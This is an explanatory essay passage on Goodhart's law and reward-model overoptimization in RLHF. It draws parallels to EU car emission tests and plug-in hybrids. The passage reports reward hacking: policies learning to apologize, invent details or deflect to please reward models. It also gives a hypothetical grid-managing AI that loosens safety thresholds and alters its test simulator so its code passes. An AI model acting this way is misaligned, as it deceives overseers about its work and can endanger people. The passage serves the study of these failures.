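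The extremal variant occurs when optimization pushes a system into conditions unlike those in which people observed the proxy working. They may have fitted too simple a relationship to ordinary cases, such as a straight line through slightly curved data, which becomes inaccurate far outside that range. The relationship may also be different at the extremes. For example, an instrument that reads too low in very strong winds can predict wind damage well on most days but poorly in a storm.

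In the causal variant, the proxy and the target have moved together in the past, but an intervention that changes the proxy does not change the target in the same way. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' recorded grades without teaching them anything.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a story, which may not be true, about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

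Gao and colleagues used these variants to interpret their coefficients. The proxy score and the gold reward both rise roughly in proportion to d at first, but the gold reward rises more slowly. They suggest that the difference between the two slopes is the regressional loss, which ties this variant to the coefficient a. They expect the extremal variant to be mostly responsible for b, which bends the curve downwards. As the policy moves away from its starting behaviour, it produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. Gao and colleagues thought the causal variant would look much like noise in their data, and did not expect the adversarial one to appear.

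Gao and colleagues did not test this interpretation separately. It fits their finding that b is smaller for larger reward models, but so does any explanation in which larger reward models make fewer serious mistakes.

### Why ordinary noise is not enough

The regressional variant has a simple formula. Let X be the target and Z the noise, and suppose that they are independent and that both follow bell curves. The proxy is X + Z. Among cases whose proxy is a given amount above average, the target is above average by

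proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose that how much pupils learn varies between schools with a variance of 4, and that luck in the exam adds noise with a variance of 1. Learning then accounts for 0.8 of the variance in results. If a ministry picks schools whose results are 2.5 points above average, their pupils have learned 2 points more than average. At schools with results 5 points above average, pupils have learned 4 points more. The gap between results and learning has doubled from 0.5 to 1, but learning keeps rising however selective the ministry becomes. Even with a noise variance of 16, when the fraction falls to 0.2 and most of a high score is luck, a higher score still means more learning on average.

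This formula isn't specific to language models. Anyone who selects on a noisy score, whether for answers, schools or loan officers, should expect a growing gap, and a larger one when the score is noisier. The initial rise in the laboratory curves has an equally general explanation. Aouad and colleagues derived their limit of σ√(2K) for choices among values that follow a bell curve, and the limit holds whatever those values describe.

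But the gold reward in the experiments eventually fell, which can't happen under this formula. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise must violate the formula's assumptions or something other than noise must have contributed to the fall.

### Rare but very large errors

Noise can cause a downturn if it includes enough very large errors. Suppose a company receives a great many applications from people whose ability follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each applicant's score equals their ability, except that a clerical error adds between 100 and 10,000 points to one score in a thousand, at random. If the company keeps the top tenth of scorers, their average ability is about 1.7. If it keeps the top hundredth, the average is about 2.4. But if it keeps only the top thousandth, it selects only people whose scores were raised by the error, and their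 average ability is back to 0.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how the outcome depends on the distribution of the errors. In most of their cases, the errors are independent of the target, and selection keeps only the options with the highest proxy values. If the target and the errors both follow bell curves, the target keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If the target is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the target rises and then levels off. But if the errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are much less rare, the target rises, then falls sharply to its average before selection.

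The fall happens because, with power-law errors, the larger the error an option needs to pass the threshold, the further past it the option is likely to be. Options with a low target value need larger errors to pass, so among those that pass, the worse ones tend to have higher scores. Raising the threshold then removes the better ones first.

The fall can begin early. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for power-law errors, a proxy that has a 0.99 correlation with the target is safe for choosing the top 14 percent of options, but not a smaller share. Choosing the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. However, the rule assumes that the target has an upper limit. If the target also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the errors, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter, because a few options are so good that error contributes little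 to their scores. Even when the errors had the heavier tail, the fall in one example didn't start until selection reached about one option in four million.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a real case that resembles the clerical errors. AI agents tried to discover motifs, short recurring patterns in DNA, and a small synthetic test served as the proxy for a larger benchmark. In one pool of attempts, the attempt that scored highest on the small test was an outlier that did badly on the benchmark. When the experimenters used the small test to choose the best of N attempts from this pool, the benchmark result got worse as N grew. In a pool without such outliers, it improved and then levelled off.

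Heavy tails probably did not bend the curves in the original experiments, though. Kwa and colleagues looked for extreme scores in two openly available reward models by sampling tens of thousands of texts and by searching directly for strings that one of the models scored highly. A policy that gave the highest-scoring string they found in 1 percent of its answers would be about 13 nats from its starting behaviour, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Gao and colleagues used different reward models, but these results give no sign of enormous errors that a policy could exploit while staying close to its starting behaviour.

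Independent errors also can't explain a fall below the starting level, since in the limit the optimizer is choosing at random with respect to the target. The fitted formulas do go below zero at high KL divergence, which requires errors that favour bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the largest errors go with the worst values of the target, and the harm has no limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n raises the true reward to about 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. The true reward falls from the start if the proxy most overrates an output that is already common.

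Economies may well have heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite work that finds power laws throughout economics, and they suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users can create them. But the errors in question are differences between the proxy and the target, which nobody can plot where the target is hard to measure. The errors that matter are also too rare to appear in most records. A bank can't use records of a thousand loans to estimate the risk of an enormous loss that occurs on one loan in a million. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore a reason to think that overoptimization could happen in an economy, but they don't provide a way to calculate when.

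### Goods that compete for the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proposed an explanation that involves no noise. Neth restates their model and examines its conditions in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The model describes the world as a list of features. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up resources and has a minimum level. The proxy counts only some of the features.

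Neth's example with two goods could also describe a school. Let x be exam performance and y curiosity, and let the target be x + y. Neither can fall below 0. The school has 20 units of teaching time and needs 2^x + 2^y units to achieve x and y, so each additional point in either takes twice as much time as the one before. The school starts with 3 of each, which uses 16 units, and then an inspector begins to reward x alone. The table assumes that the school keeps curiosity at 3 until it runs out of spare time.

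| Exam performance x | Curiosity y | Teaching time used | Target x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The turning point comes when the spare time runs out. Until then, the school can improve exam results without losing anything that anyone values. After that, each equal improvement takes away more curiosity than the last. In the final step, the school loses a whole unit of curiosity to gain 0.08 in exam performance.

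Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this end point is general. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum.

Neth disagrees with the original paper about whether the target ends up lower than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a condition called Compactness, which requires that, for any level of the target, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Under this condition, the target can fall arbitrarily low, provided that the floor of some omitted feature is low enough. Neth objects that the floor may not be low. If the school starts with 2 of each good, the target is 4 at the start and 4.25 at the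 end. On the path assumed in the table, it would climb to 6 in between, so the school would overoptimize and still finish slightly better off than it began. Compactness also excludes any target with a lower bound, although proxies can fail for such targets too.

Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature omitted from the proxy is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy must then leave things worse than they are now. The school meets this condition if it starts with 3 of each good, because it can reach at most 4.25 without any curiosity, but not if it starts with 2. To use the condition, an economist would only need to rank states from better to worse, without assigning them numbers.

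Economies probably meet the scarcity assumption better than any other assumption behind these explanations. Teachers' time, nurses' attention, land and money are all scarce, and both measured and unmeasured goals draw on them. In the call centre, a worker could use each minute spent on a hard case to finish two easy calls instead. Gao and colleagues compared the extremal failure of their reward models to a proxy that leaves out relevant features, and noted that the 2020 model produced very similar curves in toy settings. Scarcity alone can therefore produce a rise and fall.

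However, the model assumes that cutting an omitted good always frees resources for the measured ones. This is false where the omitted good helps to produce them. For example, pupils with no curiosity at all may do worse in exams, which gives the school a reason to stop before it reaches the floor. Laws and professional standards can also raise the floors. And as Neth points out, the theorem describes only where optimization ends up, not how fast it gets there. The shape of the curve depends on the resources each step takes, and in the school example it comes from the invented rule that each step takes twice as much as the last. Only the existence of the effect and some comparisons carry over, such as that higher floors limit the damage.

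### Running into the limits of the possible

A proxy can include everything that matters and still become harmful if it weights those things wrongly. Karwowski and colleagues explain the downturns in their simulated problems geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction of travel. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the target's, following it through the interior of the shape raises both rewards. When the path hits a side, it has to turn and move along that side, which still raises the proxy but may lower the target.

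A hypothetical clinic with ten staff hours can illustrate this. A scan takes two hours and a consultation takes one. Each gives patients one unit of benefit, but the clinic's funding formula awards three points for a scan and one for a consultation. The clinic starts with one of each, then expands in proportion to the points by adding three scans and one consultation. This uses all ten hours and raises the benefit from 2 to 6 and the score from 4 to 14. The clinic can then raise its score only by replacing both consultations with a fifth scan, which increases the score to 15 but reduces the benefit to 5.

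If the formula gave 1.5 points for a scan, the clinic would gain by replacing scans with consultations once it ran out of hours. It would end with ten consultations and no scans, the best possible result for patients. The wrong weight does no lasting harm as long as a scan is worth less than two points. Just above two points, the clinic ends up at the opposite extreme. Karwowski and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in the angle between the proxy and the true reward. This helps explain why only about a fifth of their cases had a downturn, since many paths turn in a harmless direction when they reach a limit.

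Karwowski and colleagues also proved that, for an optimizer that always takes the steepest route, the proxy rises less per unit of distance each time the path hits a new side. In the clinic, the score rises by ten points on the way to the limit and by only one point afterwards. A slowdown in the proxy is therefore a possible warning, and people can see it without measuring the target. The researchers used this to build a stopping rule. It prevented every downturn in their experiments, but it stopped optimization so early that it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the problem.

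Economies run into limits on staff, land and hours, but the stopping rule also requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the target, and nobody has one for profit or exam results. Without that bound, a slowdown is hard to interpret. A clinic's score may level off just because the clinic has already made the easy improvements.

### Choosing among very many outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a far stronger optimizer, one that knows its environment and picks the best-scoring policy available. They assume that most conceivable outcomes are close to worthless and that today's world is much better than a typical one. If the proxy contains little information about the target, the outcome it ranks highest is not much better than one drawn at random, and therefore much worse than the present, so bringing it about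 would be a catastrophe. An incompetent agent is safe because serious damage takes skill. In their example, an AI system that manages a power grid's software is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes.

They calculated how much information a safe proxy would need. In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, p the probability that any given outcome is attainable, and v the required probability that the agent's choice is safe. The proxy must then contain at least

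(1/p) × [v log(v/s) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about the target, with logarithms to base 2. The expression in square brackets is large when safe outcomes are rare. The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, and so has to supply information about many of them.

If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable and v is 0.5, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. The argument therefore depends on much more extreme values, which Marklund and colleagues have in mind. In their model, an outcome is a whole history of future observations. Specifying one might take terabytes, and they think a designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

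The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People generalize, so someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad doesn't need separate instructions for the next city. Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same value. They argue that the minimum can stay just as high, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable under the same circumstances, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to its value. In an economy the two are connected, because people build locks, courts and circuit breakers to make bad outcomes unattainable.

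For weaker optimizers, they proved a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization will improve on the starting point, provided that the starting policies are not all equally good. The model therefore allows for early gains followed by catastrophe. But the law guarantees improvement only for a suitably chosen proxy, and societies mostly have to use the measures they can get. No firm today can search all attainable outcomes, so the catastrophe result is relevant to what much more capable AI might do with a fixed objective, rather than to existing bonuses and league tables.

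### Whether a downturn is the normal case

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further than any of these models, arguing that strong optimization plausibly harms the target by default because better outcomes depend on narrow conditions that real proxies are unlikely to meet. They also argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance.

The claim that a downturn is the default is doubtful, because a downturn also requires certain conditions, such as a low enough floor under an omitted good or a wrong enough weight. Maier and colleagues could cite a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, a proxy is guaranteed to be safe from this kind of failure only if it ranks all policies as the target does, apart from trivial cases. But even if some change would raise the proxy and lower the target, an optimizer won't necessarily make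 it. Most of the runs by Karwowski and colleagues had no downturn.

Their claim about where the turning point lies is much better supported. To calculate it in advance, someone would need to know how often huge errors occur, what the omitted goods are worth and how low they can go, or how far the proxy's weights are from the right ones. Knowing any of these requires knowledge of the target, and people adopted the proxy because the target was hard to measure. Without this calculation, a school inspector who visits classrooms once a year can still notice that curiosity has fallen and change what the school is rewarded for.

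## Retraining the reward model during optimization

In the basic experiment, Gao and colleagues trained each reward model once and kept it fixed, even after the gold reward had begun to fall. Many developers now use iterated RLHF, in which they stop optimizing after a while, collect new comparisons between the policy's current answers, train a new reward model and optimize again. The new comparisons let them correct the reward model on the strange answers that a heavily optimized policy produces, few of which appeared in the first comparisons.

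### A prediction for several rounds

Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they used their reinforcement learning formula to predict its result. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d from its starting behaviour in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k, so by the formula it adds

(d/k) × (a − b log(d/k))

to the gold reward. The sum over k rounds is

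R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

which is the original formula plus b d log k.

With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.3 and a single reward model, the gold reward peaks at about 3.1 when d is about 10 and falls to about 2.0 by d = 20. With four reward models, each round covers a distance of 5, ends well before the turning point and adds about 2.6, which brings the gold reward to about 10.3 at d = 20. Using k rounds puts the turning point k times as far out. At a fixed distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, here about 4.2, so each additional round adds less than the one before.

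The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, so that a new reward model works as well on a much-changed policy as the first one did on the original. It also assumes that distances add up, so that a policy that moves 5 units four times ends up 20 units from where it began. The second assumption has some support, because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

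Retraining does not change the regressional loss, because the term with a is the same for any k. If a ministry picks schools by exam results and replaces the exam every year with one that involves just as much luck, it will still pick lucky schools. The formula must also fail when k is large. At d = 20, it gives a gold reward of about 43 after a thousand rounds, and this figure rises without limit as k grows. With so many rounds, each one is very short and uses only the start of the curve, where the formula is wrong. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to break down below some minimum distance, but did not know what it was.

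### Four rounds in the laboratory

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) investigated whether retraining the reward model eliminates overoptimization, postpones it or makes it recur in new forms. They used AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million.

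In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy on these labels, then optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They tested the policies on 2,000 other instructions and ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except for one that they had the resources to run with only four.

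Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL divergence under every method of handling the data, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. The gains diminished after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained under every design. When the researchers compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores instead of the averages, the mismatch still grew at high KL divergence in all four rounds, fastest in the first.

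The researchers varied three parts of the procedure, starting with which comparisons to keep. They trained the new proxy on the latest comparisons only, on all comparisons so far, or on a fixed-size sample from every round. Using all comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, while sampling was only slightly better than using the latest ones. Since the sample also mixed old and new comparisons, the advantage of using all of them probably came mostly from having more data, up to four times as much by the last round. But the amount of data can't explain all of the improvement between rounds, because the proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in round four than in round one.

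They also tried combining the reward models themselves by averaging the scores of all the models so far, taking the lowest score, or averaging the models' parameters. With the smaller proxies, averaging the scores or the parameters did little better than using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially and came close to pooled data by the fourth round.

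Where the policy restarted mattered most for recovery. The most robust option was to restart each round from the original policy, using the new reward model. This discards the previous round's training, which limits how far the policy can improve but also removes any overoptimized behavior. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after so much optimization, which left later rounds few different answers to learn from. Blending the parameters of the latest policy with those of its own starting point produced steady improvement on average, but it could not restore the runs that had overoptimized badly.

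These results support iterated RLHF but do not confirm the formula for k rounds. The formula describes a policy that keeps moving away from its start, whereas the best results came from policies that returned to it. The runs that continued from the latest policy are closer to the formula's assumptions, but each of their rounds was long enough to overoptimize by itself. The predicted benefit comes from dividing a fixed distance into shorter rounds, which nobody tested. The loss of variety also casts doubt on whether a and b stay constant.

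Continuing to optimize is risky partly because small changes can compound over many rounds. Developers often restrain a policy by penalizing its distance from a reference model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that if developers of image generators replace the reference with the latest model after every round, the effect of the reward grows in proportion to the number of rounds, provided the reward stays fixed and each round reaches its optimum. Suppose two images are equally likely at the start and one round makes the first twice as likely as the second. After ten rounds it is 1,024 times as likely, although each round changed the model only slightly. Retraining the reward model can interrupt this, but any error that survives retraining continues to compound.

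### When new data fail to correct the error

Retraining can also reinforce an error. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy determines which answers the next reward model learns from. If the policy shifts toward answers the reward model overrates, those answers will fill the new data. Even accurate labels may not correct the mistake if the reward model is too simple to represent the target.

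Their clearest evidence comes from a small simulation. The policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the target was high only near one point. A small neural network served as the reward model. At every step, it learned the true values of five new samples, and it kept only the latest 50 samples. The policy first moved towards the best point and then drifted away from it, even though every label was correct. This collapse was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the target, and a larger network could substantially improve the result.

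Gauthier and colleagues then changed the policy's objective to include how each answer will alter the reward model at the next update. This lowers the value of answers that the reward model currently overrates. With this correction, the policy reached the best point in the simulation. They also tested the correction on a language model with about a billion parameters, using another model to judge its answers to 817 questions. The corrected version won 440 comparisons against ordinary iterated RLHF, lost 256 and tied 121. However, it used the simulated human's preferences while choosing answers, which a developer usually can't do. A version that didn't use them won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. These comparisons show that the correction helps, but not that ordinary retraining made the language model worse over time.

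The number of rounds needed also seems to depend on the error. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports how a bias amplified by RLHF changed over five rounds of retraining. Each round used pooled data and restarted from the initial model, the combination that Wolf and colleagues found most reliable. The bias grew about as much in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. Retraining largely suppressed the growth only in the fifth round, and it made the answers somewhat worse. Someone who had stopped after three rounds, when further rounds had mostly stopped helping in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, would have concluded that retraining did nothing for this bias.

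Other researchers have shortened the rounds so much that the reward model changes while the policy is being trained. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to apologize so persistently that training collapsed. The paper proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states so that it can adapt as the policy changes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates an auxiliary reward model before each update of the model it scores. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model and policy together on fresh answers, and describes the field as moving in this direction.

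Frequent updates keep the proxy trained on the policy's current behavior, but they don't necessarily add information about what the proxy is meant to measure. The self-supervised method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* updates the reward model on the policy's answers without new human labels, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' experiment the gold model labeled every new batch. An organization that revises its targets every month using only its own performance data resembles the self-supervised case.

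### Reforming an institution that cannot restart

Wolf and colleagues did not study institutions, so applying their results to one is an interpretation. Suppose the bank that pays loan officers by the number of loans they sign starts to subtract defaults from the bonus after a few bad years. This is a second round with a better proxy. To copy the most robust laboratory condition, the bank would also have to return its staff to how they worked before the first bonus. But by then the officers know which checks they can skip, some of their more careful colleagues have left, and the bad loans will stay on the books for years.

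A whole economy is even less likely to return to its base state, so it resembles the laboratory conditions that recovered worst, in which optimization continued from the latest policy or from a blend. This suggests that a better measure may repair less damage in an economy than in a laboratory that can start afresh. It also makes early revision more valuable, because a laboratory that revises too late loses one training run, while the bank cannot undo the results.

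The comparison doesn't show that late reform must fail, because the policies that continued without a restart had lost variety, and a bank may have kept some. If a few branches never introduced the bonus, their officers still know how to assess a borrower and can teach the others. Institutions can also restart in part, for example by closing a department and hiring a new team. But a partial restart may not be enough, since the blended policies failed in the worst cases, where a restart was most needed.

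Keeping old measures beside new ones is also roughly equivalent to pooling data. If the bank adds a measure of defaults but still checks borrowers' incomes, officers can't satisfy the new measure by going back to an old trick. However, the pooled data consisted of judgements about the target, while an old measure is only another proxy. Keeping old measures is therefore closer to combining old reward models, which helped much less when the models were small. A closer equivalent to pooling would be a file of past loans that experienced people had judged sound or unsound, which the bank consulted whenever it designed a new bonus.

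The bank would struggle to build such a file as quickly as Wolf and colleagues did. Their gold model labelled a thousand new pairs of answers at once, by the same standard in every round. A bank may not learn for years whether a loan was sound, and by then its officers may have found new ways to earn the bonus. Using a limited number of good judgements well matters more when they are this slow and expensive to obtain.

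*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treated reward that a policy collects without delivering quality as a form of rent-seeking, the economists' term for getting paid without producing anything of value. The policies learned to supply whatever their reward model rewarded but could not verify. Under one reward model they invented specific details, and under the other they deflected. The researchers then added random audits that penalized the policy. With the expected penalty held constant, frequent audits with small penalties improved the quality of the answers, as rated by a judge, while rare audits with large ones barely changed it.

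For the bank, this would favour checking a few loans every week over a large investigation once a decade. But the difference may be smaller among people, because loan officers can learn from reading about a colleague who went to prison, whereas a policy in training learns only from penalties it receives and may hardly ever receive a rare one.

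## Measures that were replaced: car emission tests and school examinations

Governments were replacing unreliable measures long before AI developers began to retrain reward models. Long records of carbon dioxide emissions from new cars in Europe and of American schoolchildren's test results show what happened. The companies or schools had strong reasons to improve an official number, while someone else separately measured what that number was supposed to represent. These separate measures are imperfect, but they can help show whether the intended outcome got worse or only improved more slowly than the official number.

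### Twenty minutes on rollers

Technicians measure a car's official CO2 emissions by driving it on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds and analysing the exhaust. Until 2017, the EU used a sequence called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which lasted about 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres and involved only gentle acceleration. The target is low emissions on the road, and the proxy is a low figure in the test.

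Carmakers made a voluntary agreement in 1998 to bring the test figure down, and several countries began to tax cars by it. In 2009 the EU made reductions binding. The average figure for new cars had to fall to 130 grams per kilometre by 2015 and 95 by 2021, with a separate target for each manufacturer. The eventual fine was 95 euros per excess gram for every car sold, so a company that sold a million cars and missed its target by one gram would owe 95 million euros.

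A more efficient engine lowers emissions both in the roller test and on the road, but other changes lowered them mainly in the test. The car stood still for about a quarter of the test, so a system that switches the engine off when the car stops saved more fuel there than it does for most drivers. Manufacturers could also legally raise the tyre pressure and start the test with a full battery.

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compare cars' official CO2 figures with their emissions on the road in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*. For the years before 2021, they use data from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record how much fuel they buy and how far they drive. On-road emissions exceeded the official figures by about 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 percent for those registered in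 2016.

Older ICCT reports give higher numbers, such as 9 percent for 2001 and 42 percent for 2016, because they averaged many sources from several countries. Some of those sources covered company cars, whose drivers often don't pay for fuel and whose gap is about 8 percentage points larger. Spritmonitor's users mostly own their cars. The two series show the same trend, but a starting point from one shouldn't be compared with an end point from the other.

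Cars' on-road emissions can fall even as the gap between them and the official figures grows. The ICCT's 2024 report *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* follows combustion and hybrid cars from 2009 to 2022 and converts the later official figures to the scale of the old test. The official average fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre, while the on-road average fell from 172 to 162. The gap therefore doubled, from about 18 to 37 percent of the official figure. These figures also imply that much of the gap already existed by 2009, before the EU could fine manufacturers.

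### A new test for the same cars

From September 2017 the EU phased in the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a longer and faster test that gave manufacturers less leeway. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was about 30 percent measured against the old test and about 8 percent against the new one. This difference comes entirely from the test, since testing a car differently doesn't reduce its emissions. Similarly, retraining a reward model doesn't improve existing answers. In both cases the benefit comes later, if the new measure makes it harder to improve the score without improving the target.

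The gap soon began to grow again. The ICCT's 2024 report put it at 14 percent for 2022. Díaz and colleagues, using more recent Spritmonitor data, give 11 to 12 percent for 2021 to 2023 and find no further growth in 2024. Some of the early increase may be an artefact of inflated official figures, which would have made the initial gap too small. The EU planned to calculate later targets from the first WLTP figures, which gave manufacturers a reason to declare high ones, and in 2018 the European Commission reported signs that some were doing so.

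Better data began to arrive in 2021, when the EU required new cars to carry meters that record fuel use and distance. The EEA, the EU's environment agency, publishes the results. Díaz and colleagues studied nearly 8 million cars and found a gap of 18 percent for combustion and ordinary hybrid cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent for those registered in 2023. Joining these figures to the Spritmonitor series would create a sudden jump in 2021, probably because the meters also cover company cars, and companies register around 60 percent of new cars in Europe.

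According to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, the carmakers' association ACEA had objected to the 2024 findings, arguing that the website's data were not fully representative and that the official meters had not been running long enough to show a trend. ACEA was right about the website's data, but they turned out to understate the gap. As for the trend, both sources show an increase of about 1.5 percentage points between 2021 and 2023.

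That is less than one point a year, whereas the gap grew by more than two points a year under the old test between 2001 and 2016. The slower growth fits the finding of Wolf and colleagues that overoptimization shrinks when a better reward model replaces the old one. But the WLTP has had only one round so far, and it came with other changes. For instance, the European Commission notes that national authorities must now test cars already in use to verify the official figures.

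### How much of the improvement was real

Dividing the percentage fall in on-road emissions by the percentage fall in official emissions gives a rough estimate of what share of the reported improvement was real. The table does this for the two ICCT reports.

| New cars included | Period | Official fall | Fall on the road | Share that was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion and hybrid | 2009–2022 | 19.5% | 5.8% | 30% |
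| All | 2009–2020 | 26% | 12% | 46% |
| All | 2018–2023 | 28% | 15% | 54% |
| All except zero-emission | 2018–2023 | 16% | 1% | 6% |

The shares are approximate, partly because the two percentages have different baselines. The share in the top row is 36 percent when counted in grams (10 out of 28). The on-road averages for whole fleets are also estimates. For example, Díaz and colleagues had no meter data for plug-in hybrids registered before 2021 and assumed that they emitted as much as those registered in 2021.

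Almost all of the real improvement after 2018 came from battery-electric cars. They have no exhaust emissions in the laboratory or on the road, so a manufacturer that sells more of them improves both the proxy and the target. Neither includes emissions from power stations or battery factories. The official average fell by a further 10 grams to 96.7 in 2025, mainly because the share of battery-electric cars rose to 18.9 percent, according to provisional data from the EEA.

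On-road emissions fell faster in the later years, whereas in the reward model experiments the gold reward improves most at the start. Emissions fell by 12 percent in the eleven years to 2020 and by 15 percent in the five years to 2023, two periods that overlap by two years. A plausible reason is that manufacturers could meet the early, loose targets partly with changes that lowered emissions more in the test than on the road, while the 95-gram target was too low to meet with such changes alone. Electric cars had also become cheaper. If that is right, harder optimization of the proxy pushed companies towards electric cars, which also lowered on-road emissions. The formulas from the reward model experiments cannot describe this acceleration, because their slope only declines.

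### Plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids have a battery that drivers can charge from a socket and an engine for when it runs down. Their official figure depends on a guess about how people use them. In simplified form, it is

u × E + (1 − u) × F

where E is the test result with a charged battery, F the result with an empty one, and u the utility factor, the share of distance that drivers are supposed to cover while the battery still has charge. The testers read u off a curve that rises with the car's electric range.

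Suppose a car emits 5 grams with a charged battery and 150 with an empty one, and its utility factor on the curve is 0.8. Its official figure is 34 grams. If the manufacturer fits a bigger battery and the factor rises to 0.9, the official figure drops to 19.5. But a car that is never plugged in will still emit 150 grams, or slightly more if the bigger battery makes it heavier.

The invented example resembles what happened with plug-in hybrids. Díaz and colleagues found that those registered in 2021 emitted 265 percent more on the road than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401 percent more, or about five times the official figure. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) lists three causes: drivers charge the cars less often than the formula assumes, the engine often runs even in electric mode, and having two sets of machinery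 makes the cars heavy. The ICCT calculates that plug-in hybrids registered between 2021 and 2025 will emit about 100 million tonnes more CO₂ than the official figures imply if each is driven 240,000 kilometres in its lifetime.

The percentages overstate how fast the problem is growing, because the official figure they are measured against keeps shrinking. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of EEA data by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that the official average fell from 28 grams for cars registered in 2023 to 24 for those registered in 2024, while the on-road average rose from 138 to 145. The gap grew from 386 to 500 percent of the official figure, but only by about a tenth in grams, from 110 to 121.

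Those numbers are also the closest the car data come to showing overoptimization, because the proxy improved by about 15 percent while the target got 5 percent worse. A single year is weak evidence, though, and the two samples contain different cars. The most recent registrations are the least complete, and Díaz and colleagues warn that the early data may include too many expensive models, which are more likely to transmit their readings to the manufacturer.

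On the road, the new plug-in hybrids still emit 14 percent less than conventional cars, which T&E puts at 169 grams. If a conventional car's real emissions exceed its official figure by about 19 percent, the official figure would be around 142 grams. Selling a plug-in hybrid instead therefore cuts a manufacturer's official emissions by about 118 grams and its real emissions by 24. If the plug-in hybrid replaces an electric car, real emissions rise by 145 grams. Whether plug-in hybrids have helped or harmed the target depends on what their buyers would have bought otherwise, which the meters can't record.

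### Correcting the score with on-road data

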